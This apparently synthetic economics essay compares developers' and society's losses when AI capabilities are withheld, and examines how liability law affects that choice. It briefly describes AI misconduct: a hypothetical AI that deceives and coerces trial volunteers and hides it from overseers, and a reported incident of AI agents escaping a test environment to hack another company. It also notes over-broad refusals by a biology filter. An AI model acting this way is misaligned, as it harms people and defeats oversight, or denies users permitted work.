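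The NSA is considering requiring security clearances for sensitive cryptography work and limiting commercial AI users' searches for weaknesses in algorithms, according to The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*. Limits on users could block much ordinary defensive work. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, encryption software used by billions of devices, that would have let an attacker run a convincing fake of a bank's website. The flaw was in the program rather than the underlying mathematics, but a crude filter might block searches for either kind of flaw.

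*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, by the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026), supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing discovery. People trust an encryption system because experts have tried for years to break it and failed. She argues that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few labs, so a pause would not stop adversaries from making them. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, and the two labs that cite her argument also have an interest in continuing their research.

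Her objection is strongest if adversaries can find the weaknesses without help. Suppose an adversary will find one in 24 months, and users need 18 months after a warning to change their encryption. If a friendly lab finds the weakness today, users finish with six months to spare. If a pause delays the lab's discovery by a year, they finish in month 30, after six months of exposure.

If the adversary could get the method only by stealing it, the same pause would protect users, because there would be nothing to steal. Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses, which is some evidence that others could too, although an adversary may not have models as strong as the labs' unreleased ones. A pause would also not protect the findings the labs already hold.

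## Comparing the developer's loss with society's

An analyst who has estimated the developer's lost profit, rivals' gain, lost user surplus and lost spillovers can use simple arithmetic to tell whether the developer or society loses more.

### The formula

Let P be the developer's lost profit, G the rivals' gain, L the user surplus lost and E the spillovers lost. Everyone the restriction affects is a developer, a rival, a user or a third party, so the social cost is

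C = P − G + L + E

Subtracting P from both sides leaves C − P = L + E − G. The developer therefore loses more than society exactly when

G > L + E

When the imaginary biologist moved to a rival, her old developer lost $60 a month (G), while society lost only $30 (L). If the better model had also made her research worth an extra $50 a month to patients (E), society's loss (L + E) would be $80 a month, which is more than the developer's $60.

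The rival's price does not affect the social cost. If the rival charged her $80 instead of $100, it would earn $40 and she would lose only $10 of surplus, so the social cost would still be 60 − 40 + 10 = $30. The difference between the developer's loss and society's depends on how the developer's profit compares with its model's advantage over the replacement. The developer earned $60 from her, but its model was worth only $30 more to her than the rival's and cost the same to run.

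If rivals sell at cost, G is zero, and the developer can lose more than society only if L or E is negative. L is rarely negative, because a well-informed customer is not usually better off after being refused the model they chose. But customers are not always well informed. In the saponin comparison, DeepSeek's model earned a higher grade than Opus 5 at a fraction of the price. Suppose the newest Opus would have charged $2.15, as Opus 5 did, and done no better than DeepSeek's model. Suppose also that Anthropic would have kept 44% of the price, about $0.95. The refusal would then have saved Quick $2.10. If DeepSeek's host earned $0.02, the social cost would have been 0.95 − 0.02 − 2.10 = −$1.17, a net gain for society because a much cheaper computation did the same job.

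A captured share is meaningless when either cost is negative, so in such cases the analyst should report the two costs in dollars.

All four terms also have to describe the same events. If the developer sells programmers the computing capacity that biologists would have used, it loses less profit, but the programmers also gain surplus, which the analyst has to subtract from L. If rivals have no spare capacity, a biologist who switches to one displaces another customer. The rivals then gain almost nothing, and L has to include the displaced customer's loss.

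### Two invented cases with the same private cost

| Invented figures, in $ million | Biology research | Coding with close rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's lost profit (P) | 200 | 200 |
| Rivals' gain (G), subtracted | 20 | 170 |
| User surplus lost (L) | 400 | 15 |
| Spillovers lost (E) | 1,000 | 5 |
| Social cost (C) | 1,580 | 50 |
| Captured share (P/C) | 13% | 400% |

In both cases the developer loses $500 million in sales, on which it would have made 40 cents of profit per dollar. Rivals with the same margin gain 10% of those sales in biology and 85% in coding, so their profits rise by $20 million in biology and $170 million in coding.

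The spillover is the least certain number in the biology case, so the next table varies only that number. The $4,800 million figure assumes that the restriction also makes drug projects less likely to succeed, and the $320 million figure assumes that only 1.6% of them would have succeeded anyway.

| Spillovers lost in biology ($ million) | Social cost ($ million) | Captured share |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 | 5,380 | 4% |
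| 1,000 | 1,580 | 13% |
| 320 | 900 | 22% |
| 0 | 580 | 34% |

Even if no patient loses anything, society loses nearly three times as much as the developer. An analyst can therefore be confident that society's loss is larger in this case, but very unsure how much larger.

The coding case depends mostly on rivals' profits. If rivals keep their prices but spend more on computing to serve each customer, they gain less, while programmers are no worse off.

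| Rivals' serving cost per dollar of sales | Rivals' gain ($ million) | Social cost ($ million) | Captured share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 cents | 170 | 50 | 400% |
| 80 cents | 85 | 135 | 148% |
| 95 cents | 21 | 199 | 101% |
| $1 | 0 | 220 | 91% |

The developer loses more than society until rivals spend about 95 cents of each dollar on serving customers. Programmers' losses could also change which loss is larger, and list prices may not reflect them. Harrison Rolfes of PitchBook argues in Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026) that Opus 4.8 can cost less per completed task than lower-priced models, because customers spend less on repeated queries and on people to check the work. If switching to a rival forced programmers to spend an extra $150 million on checking code, L would rise to $165 million and society would lose as much as the developer.

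A biology capability can also have close rivals. With the coding case's figures, rivals gain $170 million and users lose $15 million in surplus. If the switch still delays the twenty drug projects by one month, patients lose another $167 million. The social cost is then 200 − 170 + 15 + 167 = $212 million. This is slightly more than the private cost of $200 million because patients and users together lose more than rivals gain.

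### How much of an innovation's value its maker keeps

There are no real figures for a withheld capability, but economists have estimated how much of an innovation's value the innovator keeps. Nordhaus (2004), in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, puts the share at about 2.2% for US nonfarm businesses between 1948 and 2001.

The method starts with an innovation that lowers the cost of making a product. If the cost falls from $10 to $8 and the innovator keeps 7% of the saving, it sells the product for $8.14, earning 14 cents while buyers save $1.86. To estimate the innovator's share, Nordhaus compared productivity growth with profit margins across the economy. If innovators kept most of the gains, margins should have risen sharply when productivity grew quickly, but they rose only a little. Eight versions of the calculation gave a first-year share between 6% and 10%. Nordhaus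 assumed that imitation then erodes the share by 20% a year, so the innovator keeps 2.2% of the innovation's value over its whole life. Other assumptions gave between 1.3% and 3.3%.

Nordhaus counted only profit above a normal return on investment, while P includes everything a sale earns beyond the cost of serving the customer. The difference between the two can be large for an AI developer. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's adjusted operating margin was 11% in the third quarter of 2026, while PitchBook estimated its gross margin at 44% in the second quarter.

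Industries also vary widely around the economy-wide average. Nordhaus points out that drug companies appear to keep a substantial part of the value of new products, while farming has had fast productivity growth without high profits for farmers. The data were also not enough to determine the erosion rate. In one version of the calculation, increasing the rate from 10% to 40% a year raises the estimated first-year share from 3.9% to 15.7%.

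For a year-long restriction, the first-year share of about 7% is a better guide than 2.2%, since the developer misses the year in which it would have kept the largest share of the value. But neither share applies well to a capability with close rivals. Nordhaus measured what innovations are worth compared with not having them at all, while a customer whose developer withholds a coding model can buy a similar one the same day. Dividing a private cost of $200 million by 2.2% gives a social cost of about $9,100 million, which is nearly six times the social cost in the invented biology case and more than 180 times that in the coding case.

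Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying technology spillovers and product market rivalry*, come closer to comparing G with L + E. A company's research can help others that use similar technology, but it can also take sales from companies that make similar products. To separate the two effects, the three economists measured how similar US companies were in their patents and, separately, in the industries where they sold. A carmaker and a phone maker, for example, might both patent battery chemistry without competing for customers. Changes in federal and state tax incentives for research helped the economists check that research caused the effects. The benefit to other companies was much larger than the harm to competitors, and society's return on research was at least twice the company's own.

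Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2018) repeated the analysis in *Have R&D Spillovers Changed?*, using data up to 2015 and nearly three times as many companies. Their formulas break down the yearly return on an extra $100 of research as follows.

| Yearly return on an extra $100 of research | Amount |
|---|---|
| Return to the company | $13.60 |
| Part of that taken from rivals, subtracted | $10.10 |
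| Extra output at other companies | $54.20 |
| Return to society | $57.70 |

Roughly three quarters of what the company earned was business that its rivals lost, but spillovers were so large that the company still captured only about 24% of society's return, compared with 38% in the original study. A large transfer between competitors is therefore not enough to make the developer's loss exceed society's, because spillovers and lost surplus must also be small.

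Lucking and colleagues reach the $10.10 by assuming that when a competitor's research lowers a company's market value, half of the fall comes from lost output and half from lower prices. If it all came from lost output, the company's own return would be about $23.70. They also treat all companies as alike, although Bloom and colleagues found that research at smaller companies benefits society less because they tend to work in technological niches. Both studies measure companies' output, so they miss much of the surplus that goes to users.

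The $54.20 figure is a poor estimate of the loss from restricting a finished model because it reflects what companies gain by learning from each other's research. A developer that blocks biology questions has already done its research, and rivals can still learn from whatever it publishes. The restriction mainly prevents spillovers from what users would have done with the model.

### What chatbots are worth to their users

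The best evidence on user surplus from AI comes from Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*. In March 2026 they asked roughly 1,900 US adults who use AI whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in exchange for money. Each person saw one amount, chosen at random from seven between $1 and $500. The share who refused each amount gives a demand curve, and the area under it is the mean value per user, $124.50 a month. Multiplying by 115 million users and 12 months gives a US user surplus of $172 billion a year, up from $116 billion in mid-2025.

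The median user would give up every chatbot for a month for $11.40, so a minority of users accounts for most of the total. Twelve percent refused $500, and the calculation counts no one's value above that amount, so the true mean may be higher.

Nobody in the survey had to go through with the deal, and people may answer differently when they do. In *Measuring the consumer benefits of digital technologies and AI*, a set of slides, Collis reports that Facebook users' valuations were 3.5 times as high when the choice was real. If the same is true of chatbots, $172 billion is far too low, but the Facebook figure is a single result for a different product.

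Comparing this surplus with revenue from the same people over the same period shows roughly how much of the value AI companies capture, but most available revenue figures cover different people or a different period.

| Revenue figure | Amount | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, annualized, August 2026 | Over $65 billion | Worldwide, and mostly from businesses |
| OpenAI, annualized, August 2026 | Over $40 billion | Worldwide, and mostly from businesses |
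| Consumer spending forecast for 2025 | $14.2 billion | Worldwide, and a forecast |
| US revenue from AI tools, 2024 | About $7 billion | May include some sales to businesses |

Business revenue should not be compared with a survey of individuals, because the survey does not measure the benefits companies get from buying AI. MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration* describes Anthropic's growth as mostly corporate. Consumers supplied about 60% of OpenAI's revenue at the start of 2026, but by August businesses supplied more than consumers did, according to 凤凰网's *7月环比增32%，弗莱尔称OpenAI企业业务收入已超消费者业务* (2026), a Chinese account of a CNBC report.

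Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare their surplus estimate with the $14.2 billion, a forecast by the research firm Gartner that they treat as an upper limit for the United States. That was reasonable for 2025. PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Leads Consumer AI Use as OpenAI Pushes New Paid Tiers* gives a similar worldwide figure of $12 billion from the investment firm Menlo Ventures. But the market has grown quickly. If consumers still supplied 40% of OpenAI's revenue in August 2026, the company alone was earning about $16 billion a year from them.

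The most closely matched figures are in Collis' slides, which put the 2024 US user surplus from AI tools at $97 billion and US revenue from the same tools at about $7 billion. AI companies received about 7% of the combined total. Their share of the benefit was smaller because they had to pay their costs out of that revenue, including the cost of computing for free users.

There is no equally good figure for 2026, but the available data give a rough range. Bowley and Wadford (2026), in *Not quite mAInstream*, found that about 3% of Bank of America's household customers pay for AI. Most paying households spend $20 a month, according to data from PNC, another bank, reported by CBS News. If the same 3% applies to all of the roughly 130 million US households, households nationwide spend about $1 billion a year. In the survey by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, 25.5% of users had a paid subscription,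 some of them through an employer. At $20 a month, that comes to about $7 billion a year. Bank records may miss subscriptions bought through a phone's app store, while the survey may overstate how many people pay because it recruited its participants online. Advertising adds little, since OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) puts worldwide revenue from ChatGPT advertisements at $1 billion a year.

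On those figures, US consumers' spending on AI is between 0.5% and 4% of their spending and surplus combined. The range is wide, but even 4% supports the view that users get far more from chatbots than the companies do.

### Why the average chatbot is a poor guide

Multiplying the $172 billion by a developer's market share would greatly overestimate what users would lose if that developer's assistant disappeared. The survey asked people to give up every AI tool at once, but someone who loses only Claude can still use ChatGPT or Gemini. Claude had around 10.3% of the market for AI assistants at the end of May 2026, according to figures from the research firm Sensor Tower in Fortune (2026), so its users would lose much less than the roughly $18 billion a year that this calculation gives.

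Many people already use more than one AI product. Participants in the survey used 2.6 on average. Michigan Public (2026) interviewed Kirby Plessas, who pays $40 a month for both ChatGPT and Gemini and uses chatbots to plan parties and adjust cocktail recipes. She might want a lot of money to give up both. If only one stopped discussing cocktails, she could ask the other and lose almost nothing. Plessas also thinks free AI is good enough for most people. If she is right, the loss would be small even for users with one subscription.

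In their survey, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no significant difference in how much users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude valued AI. People who used several tools did not value AI significantly more than those who used one. They suggest that the average user finds it easy to substitute one tool for another.

The average may be far too low for a specialized capability. Only a few of the 1,900 participants can have been molecular biologists. The $500 limit would also have excluded most of a withheld model's value to someone like the biologists at the hypothetical institute, who lose $200 on every research task they finish with a replacement. The survey also leaves out scientific discovery, so it provides no information about E.

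To estimate L for one restriction, an analyst should change the survey's question. The survey could offer biologists, or the institutes that pay for their tools, money to give up one model's help with molecular design for a month while keeping everything else they use. Some of the offers should be real. The answers would show how much the capability is worth beyond its best substitute, which is the amount to use in the formula.

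### When a government counts only its own residents

The comparison can change when a government counts only its own residents. Suppose the developer and its owners are in country A, all its rivals and their owners are in country B, and users and third parties are split equally. The table divides the invented social costs between the two countries.

| Social cost, in $ million | Country A | Country B | World |
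|---|---|---|---|
| Biology research | 900 | 680 | 1,580 |
| Coding with close rivals | 210 | −160 | 50 |

In the coding case, country A's government counts the $200 million its own developer loses and the $10 million its programmers and other residents lose, but not the $170 million that foreign rivals gain. The national loss is therefore $210 million, slightly more than the developer's, whereas the loss to society as a whole was less than the developer's. Country B gains $160 million from the same restriction, so its government has no economic reason to want it lifted.

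In biology, withholding is a loss from every viewpoint, but the amount differs. Country A loses $900 million, more than four times what its developer loses. Country B loses $680 million because its patients wait too, although it had no say in the decision. A country with users and patients but no AI companies would lose only surplus and spillovers.

In practice, ownership crosses borders, since people in many countries hold shares in the same companies. A US agency would subtract the gains of American rivals such as OpenAI and Google, so for coding its estimate of the loss could be close to the global one. The national loss depends on how much of the $170 million gain goes abroad. If all users and third parties were also American, the national loss would exceed the developer's once more than $150 million of that gain went to foreign companies.

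Nordhaus's estimate of the share of value that innovators keep is also uncertain because inventions have effects across national borders. He compared US profits with US productivity. His data omit the productivity that American inventions add abroad, so American innovators may keep a smaller share of their inventions' worldwide value than he estimated. Foreign inventions raise US productivity, which biases his estimate downward, and he could not tell which effect was larger.

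A government may have other reasons to dislike a foreign rival's growth, such as military competition. It should list those separately, since the rival's profit is a poor measure of them.

### Which capabilities fall on which side

Working out whether the developer or society loses more takes much less information than measuring either loss, because the analyst only has to compare rivals' gain with the lost surplus and spillovers. The judgments below count gains and losses to everyone in the world.

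| Withheld capability | Who probably loses more | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday coding help, when several labs have similar models | The developer | Fairly high |
| Everyday writing and information for paying users | The developer | Moderate |
| Molecular design for early drug projects | Society | Fairly high on direction, low on size |
| Finding software flaws with a model far ahead of its rivals | Society | Fairly high |
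| Help with building frontier AI models | Society | Low |

Sales on OpenRouter are good evidence that customers, at least software developers, switch easily between models for coding. The evidence is weaker on rivals' profit per customer, which outsiders can seldom see. Rivals also gain nothing when a company stays with a model that refuses a task and does the work by hand.

The survey supports the idea that one chatbot can replace another for writing and everyday information. But a developer that turns away free users may lose nothing, because it may save more on computing than it loses in advertising revenue.

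In molecular design, society loses more than the developer if patients and researchers lose even slightly more than rivals gain. Rivals would gain a lot only if most researchers moved to another paid product, and then even a month's delay to promising projects could make society's loss larger. It is much less certain how large either loss would be. Opus 4.8 was nearly as good as Mythos Preview at designing binders, and if researchers could use it freely, both losses might be small. Society's loss would also not be the larger one if experiments and trials held up every project so much that faster design helped no patients.

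The judgment on finding flaws fits Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026. No rival was selling an equivalent to the public, so rivals gained almost nothing. The developer also had little spare computing to sell, so any harm to organizations that could have repaired their own code made society's loss larger than the developer's. The judgment doesn't apply to searches of source code since September, because Fable 5.1 now allows them.

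Help with building AI models is the hardest case. If the restriction slows rivals, they lose profit instead of gaining it, so G is negative. Some of that profit goes to the developer, which may gain overall, but the transfer doesn't increase society's total. Society still loses whatever the blocked researchers would have achieved, such as better AI for cancer research. Confidence is low because people outside Anthropic know little about who was blocked and what they did next.

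Whether the developer or society loses more can also change while the restriction lasts. When a coding model is well ahead of its rivals, programmers have no good replacement and rivals gain little, so society may lose more than the developer. Once rivals catch up, most of the developer's continuing loss becomes their profit, so society may lose less. An analyst should therefore compare the two losses for each period separately, since a yearly total could hide the change.

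## How liability changes the decision to withhold

Withholding a capability makes society better off when the harm it prevents is larger than the benefits it costs, that is, when H exceeds C. The developer makes a different comparison. It gives up only its own profit, P, and escapes only the part of the harm that it expected to pay for. If b is that borne share, the developer withholds when

b × H > P

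b includes court awards, lost reputation and the developer's own concern for victims. Liability law can raise or lower b, mainly through the courts, without changing H or C.

### When the developer and society agree

Dividing both sides by b shows that the developer withholds once H exceeds P/b. Society gains once H exceeds C. The two thresholds are the same when P/b = C, which rearranges to

b = P/C

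A developer makes the right decision about withholding a capability when the share of the harm it expects to pay for equals the share of the benefit it captures. Suppose a developer loses 13 cents for every dollar that society loses from a restriction. It decides correctly if it also expects to pay 13 cents for every dollar of harm the capability causes. If it expects to pay more, it withholds too much, and if it expects to pay less, it withholds too little.

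| Invented case | Borne share | Developer withholds when H exceeds | Society gains when H exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology research | 100% | $200 million | $1,580 million |
| Biology research | About 13% | $1,580 million | $1,580 million |
| Biology research | 5% | $4,000 million | $1,580 million |
| Coding with close rivals | 100% | $200 million | $50 million |
| Coding with close rivals | 400% | $50 million | $50 million |

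Suppose releasing the biology capability would cause $1,000 million of expected harm. A developer with full liability withholds it, giving up $200 million of profit to avoid paying $1,000 million. Society gives up $1,580 million to avoid the same harm, so it is $580 million worse off. If the expected harm is instead $3,000 million and the developer bears 5% of it, the developer expects to pay $150 million, which is less than its $200 million profit, so it releases the capability. Society is then $1,420 million worse off than if the developer had withheld it.

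In the coding case, even full liability is too weak to make the developer withhold. With $100 million of expected harm, the developer would rather pay for the damage than lose $200 million in profit. Society would gain $50 million from withholding, because most of the developer's lost profit would go to rivals and programmers would hardly notice the change.

Economists usually advise making a company pay for all the harm it causes. That advice depends on the company also receiving all the benefit, which it does not in either case. No other single share of the harm would suit both cases either. If the law set the share at 13%, which is correct for the biology capability, the developer would keep selling the coding capability until expected harm reached $1,580 million, more than 30 times the correct threshold.

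Courts may also measure harm differently from H, which leaves out damage that attackers would have done with another model. Suppose attackers would do $400 million of expected damage with the coding model, but could do $300 million with a rival's. Withholding avoids only $100 million. If a court charged the developer for the whole $400 million, the borne share would be 400%, and the developer would correctly withhold. The developer would probably argue that it shouldn't pay for attacks that would have happened anyway. If it won, full liability would again be too weak to make it withhold.

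### Strict liability and negligence

Tort law lets people claim compensation for injuries that others cause them, and it has two main rules for accidents. Under strict liability, anyone who does something dangerous pays for the harm it causes, however careful they were. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil gives a neighbour's pet tiger and rubble from blasting with dynamite as examples, and argues that developing the most advanced AI is similar. Under negligence, an injurer pays only if they failed to take reasonable care.

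A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, would make developers of frontier AI strictly liable. It would also void contracts that require others to reimburse the developer. Without such a provision, a developer with enough bargaining power could make the hospital or drug company that used its model pay the damages, and the share the developer bears would stay low.

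Negligence depends on what counts as reasonable care. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand proposed comparing the burden of a precaution with the chance of an accident multiplied by the resulting loss. If the burden is smaller, a careful person takes the precaution. When the precaution is withholding a capability, this product is roughly H. The burden could be either P or C, depending on whose losses the court counts.

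In the invented biology case with $1,000 million of expected harm, a court would find the release negligent if it counted only the developer's burden of $200 million, but reasonable if it also counted what biologists and patients would have lost, which would raise the burden to $1,580 million. American law gives a court some basis for the wider count. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary by the American Law Institute, a court weighs a risk against the usefulness of the conduct, including the social value of the interest it serves.

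A court that counted lost benefits correctly would not need to match the borne share to the captured share. If expected harm were below $1,580 million, releasing the biology capability would not be negligent, so the developer would owe nothing and would release it. Above that figure, the developer would owe compensation, and a borne share of at least 13% would make it withhold. Full liability for negligence would therefore lead to the right decision in a case where full strict liability does not.

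A negligence rule can't correct the developer's decision in the coding case in the same way. Releasing the capability with $100 million of expected harm would be negligent, but the developer would still rather pay $100 million in expected damages than lose $200 million by withholding it.

A court would also find the wider count hard to make. Victims of an attack can testify, but patients who got a drug six months sooner don't know they have a reason to. The court would need an estimate of spillovers, which is the least certain number in the comparison. Lawyers for the victims would more likely argue that the developer should have used a better filter or checked its customers. That argument is easier to judge, because the social cost of a filter that blocks few harmless requests is only slightly higher than the developer's private cost.

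Victims may also be unable to prove that a developer was careless, because it is hard to inspect how AI systems reach their decisions. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, reports that many scholars favour strict liability for this reason. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, also questions whether negligence liability is adequate when reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk that an AI agent harms outsiders.

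Geistfeld nevertheless objects to strict liability as a general answer. It can leave the people it protects worse off if it raises their cost of insuring against injury by more than the extra safety is worth. Even if insurance were cheap, strict liability could also harm patients if it led a developer to withhold a model that would have helped to develop a medicine they need.

### Firms that cannot pay

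A company can't pay more in damages than it has. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the economist Steven Shavell showed that parties who could not fully pay for the harm they might cause have too little reason to take care and too much reason to do risky things. They also have less reason to buy insurance, because much of the payout would cover damages they could not have paid themselves.

The next table applies this to a hypothetical developer of the biology capability. The developer is legally liable for all harm but can pay at most $130 billion, about as much as Anthropic had left in October 2026 from the money it had raised.

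| Invented attack | Chance that withholding removes | Avoided harm (H) | Developer's expected payment | Developer's choice | Better for society |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion of damage | 1 in 10 | $1,000 million | $1,000 million | Withhold | Release |
| $2 trillion of damage | 1 in 1,000 | $2,000 million | $130 million | Release | Withhold |

The same law makes this developer too cautious about moderate attacks and not cautious enough about catastrophes. It bears 100% of the harm from the smaller attack but only 6.5% of the harm from the larger one, which is about half its captured share.

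The owners may stand to lose more than the company's cash. If investors valued the company at $1 trillion and a judgment wiped it out, the expected loss from the larger attack would be $1,000 million and the borne share would be 50%. The developer would then withhold, as it should. Concern for victims isn't capped at the company's value, because its leaders can care more about two million deaths than about the company's survival.

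Shavell also found that limited assets do less to weaken the incentive for care under negligence than under strict liability. Suppose a filter costing $100 million would halve the chance of the $2 trillion attack. Under strict liability, a developer with $130 billion in assets would reduce its expected payment from $130 million to $65 million by buying the filter. That saving is less than the filter's price, so the developer wouldn't buy it. Under negligence, if a court would treat the filter as reasonable care, buying it would remove the whole $130 million, so the developer would buy it. Society would then avoid $1 billion of expected harm for $100 million.

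*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) models a single developer that sells an algorithm to N identical households. Using the algorithm may harm everyone, and the developer suffers as much as each household. Without regulation, the developer therefore considers only 1/(N + 1) of the total harm and releases some algorithms that society would be better off without.

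A charge equal to the harm that actually reaches the households solves the problem, as long as the developer can pay it in full and everyone agrees about the risks. In the model, the developer faces no competitors and sets each household's price at the most that household would pay. Nobody else benefits, so the developer's captured share is 100%, and the right borne share is also 100%. Full liability can be too strong when the developer captures less of the benefit. In the invented biology case, the captured share is 13%, so the same charge would be far too high.

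Guerreiro and colleagues then cap the charge at the developer's revenue. The developer ignores any damage above the cap, so it releases some moderately risky algorithms that it would otherwise have withheld. It may also skip testing on a small group of users, because the cap limits what it would owe if the damage were severe.

Disagreement about risk causes another problem. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025), a later version of the paper, shows that charging developers for actual damage fails to align their decisions with society's interests if they are more optimistic than the rest of society. If society puts the chance of an attack at 1 in 1,000 and a fully liable developer puts it at 1 in 10,000, the developer behaves as if it bore only 10% of the harm. In the biology case, it would withhold once society's estimate of H passed $2,000 million.

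The assumption fits some developers better than others. Anthropic, for example, blocked more biology uses of Fable 5 than its critics thought necessary. A developer that worries more than society does acts as if it bore a larger share of the harm than the law assigns it, so stricter liability could push its decisions further from the right ones.

### Weil's case for punitive damages

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, the law professor Gabriel Weil (2024) makes the fullest argument for relying on liability. He starts from the fact that developers don't bear the risks they impose on others. He prefers liability to a tax because outsiders can't easily measure how much risk each decision by a lab adds, whereas courts can often trace an injury to a particular system and its developer. A company that expects to pay for harm also has a reason to look for new safety methods,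 while a regulator can usually require only known ones.

Liability is difficult to apply to the largest harms. If an AI system caused a catastrophe, the damages would bankrupt the developer, or the courts might no longer be functioning. Weil proposes charging the developer for the risk of catastrophe when a smaller accident reveals it.

In his example, an AI system running a clinical trial struggles to recruit volunteers, so it deceives and coerces people into joining and hides this from its overseers. The drug injures 100 participants, causing each $100,000 of harm, so ordinary compensation comes to $10 million. The jury finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. That risk had an expected cost of $2 billion, so each injured participant receives $20 million in punitive damages on top of compensation.

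This would raise the share of the harm that developers bear where limited assets keep that share lowest. A developer that could never pay $1 trillion might well be able to pay $2 billion. But the $2 billion award covers the risk only if the risk is nearly certain to come to light through an accident like this. If one in ten equally risky deployments led to a lawsuit, developers would pay an average of $200 million per deployment, a tenth of the expected harm. The award would have to be $20 billion to make up the difference.

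Weil recognises obstacles in existing law. American courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, which victims of an AI accident could seldom prove. The US Supreme Court also said in 2003 that few awards above a single-digit ratio of punitive to compensatory damages would be constitutional. The ratio in Weil's example is 200 to 1, which gives punitive damages of $2 billion. A ratio of nine to one would reduce them to $90 million, or 4.5% of that amount. He argues that state courts or legislatures could reform the doctrine, and that some precedents support high ratios.

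Weil (2024), in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, proposes further changes, including strict liability for training and deploying advanced systems, a broader test of which harms a developer could have foreseen, and compulsory insurance. The foreseeability test matters for a withheld biology capability because the developer can argue that it isn't responsible for an attacker's crime. Insurance would make a developer pay for risk as soon as it released a model, and would involve an insurer with its own money at stake. But no private insurer has enough assets to cover a $2 trillion pandemic.

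A jury would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that did not happen. Weil replies that every policy on AI risk depends on such an estimate, and that a jury would at least know how the system had failed. This is a fair reply to supporters of regulation, but it doesn't make the estimate accurate. In the biology case, a jury that put the chance of a pandemic at 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 1,000 would award ten times as much.

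Weil also accepts that the method works badly if catastrophes aren't preceded by smaller accidents. In a discussion of his post *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, he concedes that developers might learn to prevent the small accidents that lead to lawsuits without doing much about the catastrophic risk. In biology, for example, a filter could stop every amateur poisoner and still miss the one expert group capable of starting a pandemic. Weil responds that punitive damages should depend on how closely the two risks are correlated, so that preventing the small accident would usually also reduce the large risk.

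### Benefits that the developer does not receive

Weil was replying to Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who had argued that tort law should have a smaller role in AI governance. They worried that strict liability might hinder innovation, and pointed out that AI development can benefit people who don't pay for it. The law professor Keith Hylton had raised a similar concern in *A Positive Theory of Strict Liability* (2008), where he argues that strict liability suits activities that impose large risks on outsiders and give them few benefits, while negligence suits activities that benefit outsiders substantially.

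Weil answers that strict liability, if courts apply it well, holds innovation back only where the likely harm exceeds the likely benefit. This is true only if "benefit" means the developer's profit. In the hypothetical biology case, full liability stops the release once expected harm passes $200 million, although the release would still benefit society on balance until expected harm reached $1,580 million.

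His better reply is that developers can often reduce risk without giving up much of the benefit. In an invented example, releasing the biology capability as it stands causes $500 million of expected harm. The developer has a third option, a more precise filter that costs $80 million, cuts the expected harm to $50 million and blocks no useful work.

| Invented cost, in $ million | Release as it stands | Release with the filter | Withhold |
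|---|---|---|---|
| To society | 500 | 130 | 1,580 |
| To a developer that bears all the harm | 500 | 130 | 200 |
| To a developer that bears 13% of the harm | 63 | 86 | 200 |

Society is best off with the filter. The fully liable developer chooses it, but the developer that bears 13% of the harm does not, because it would pay for the whole filter and save only 13% of the harm prevented. So a borne share equal to the captured share is right for choosing between release and withholding, but too low for choosing safeguards that cost the developer money at no cost to users.

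If no such filter exists, the fully liable developer withholds, and society loses $1,580 million to avoid $500 million of harm. The strength of Weil's reply for biology therefore depends on how precise filters can become. Anthropic's August changes to Fable 5's filter are mixed evidence. They restored answers to many elementary questions, which suggests that the first filter was cruder than it had to be. They did not restore help with the professional work where most of the spillovers would be.

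Weil also replies that governments should reward outside benefits directly, through grants, tax credits or prizes, instead of excusing developers from paying for part of the harm they cause. He calls weak liability a "poorly targeted implicit subsidy" because it rewards a risky chatbot as much as a risky cancer model. He would accept weak liability only if full liability reduced outside benefits more than it reduced outside harm, and the government had no more precise way to pay for those benefits.

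The logic is sound, since full liability gives developers the right incentive to buy safeguards and a separate payment could correct their incentive to withhold. But the payment has to affect the decision to release. Weil notes that Congress already spends billions on subsidies for AI development. A grant for training a biology model lowers the cost of building it, but once the model exists, a developer that keeps the grant whether or not it releases the model still compares $200 million of profit with its expected liability.

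On balance, the case for full liability is stronger for general safety measures than for the decision to withhold a valuable research capability. A filter that rejects fewer harmless questions, better checks on customers and monitoring for attacks can all reduce harm without taking much from patients. Once those measures are in place, full strict liability pushes a developer that captures only a small share of the benefits towards withholding too much, unless the government also pays for the benefits or the courts count them.

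### The law in late 2026

On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over the July incident in which the company's AI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without necessary safeguards and misled the public about their safety. The state calls this a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that endangers the community. According to *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026), the state describes the attack as "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI says that every major lab faces the same challenge and that it has strengthened its safeguards since the incident.

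The suit would do little to change whether developers withhold models from customers, because the hack happened during OpenAI's own testing. A developer that withholds a model from every customer can still be sued over an accident in testing. Liability for such accidents gives developers a reason to contain their models better, or not to build them.

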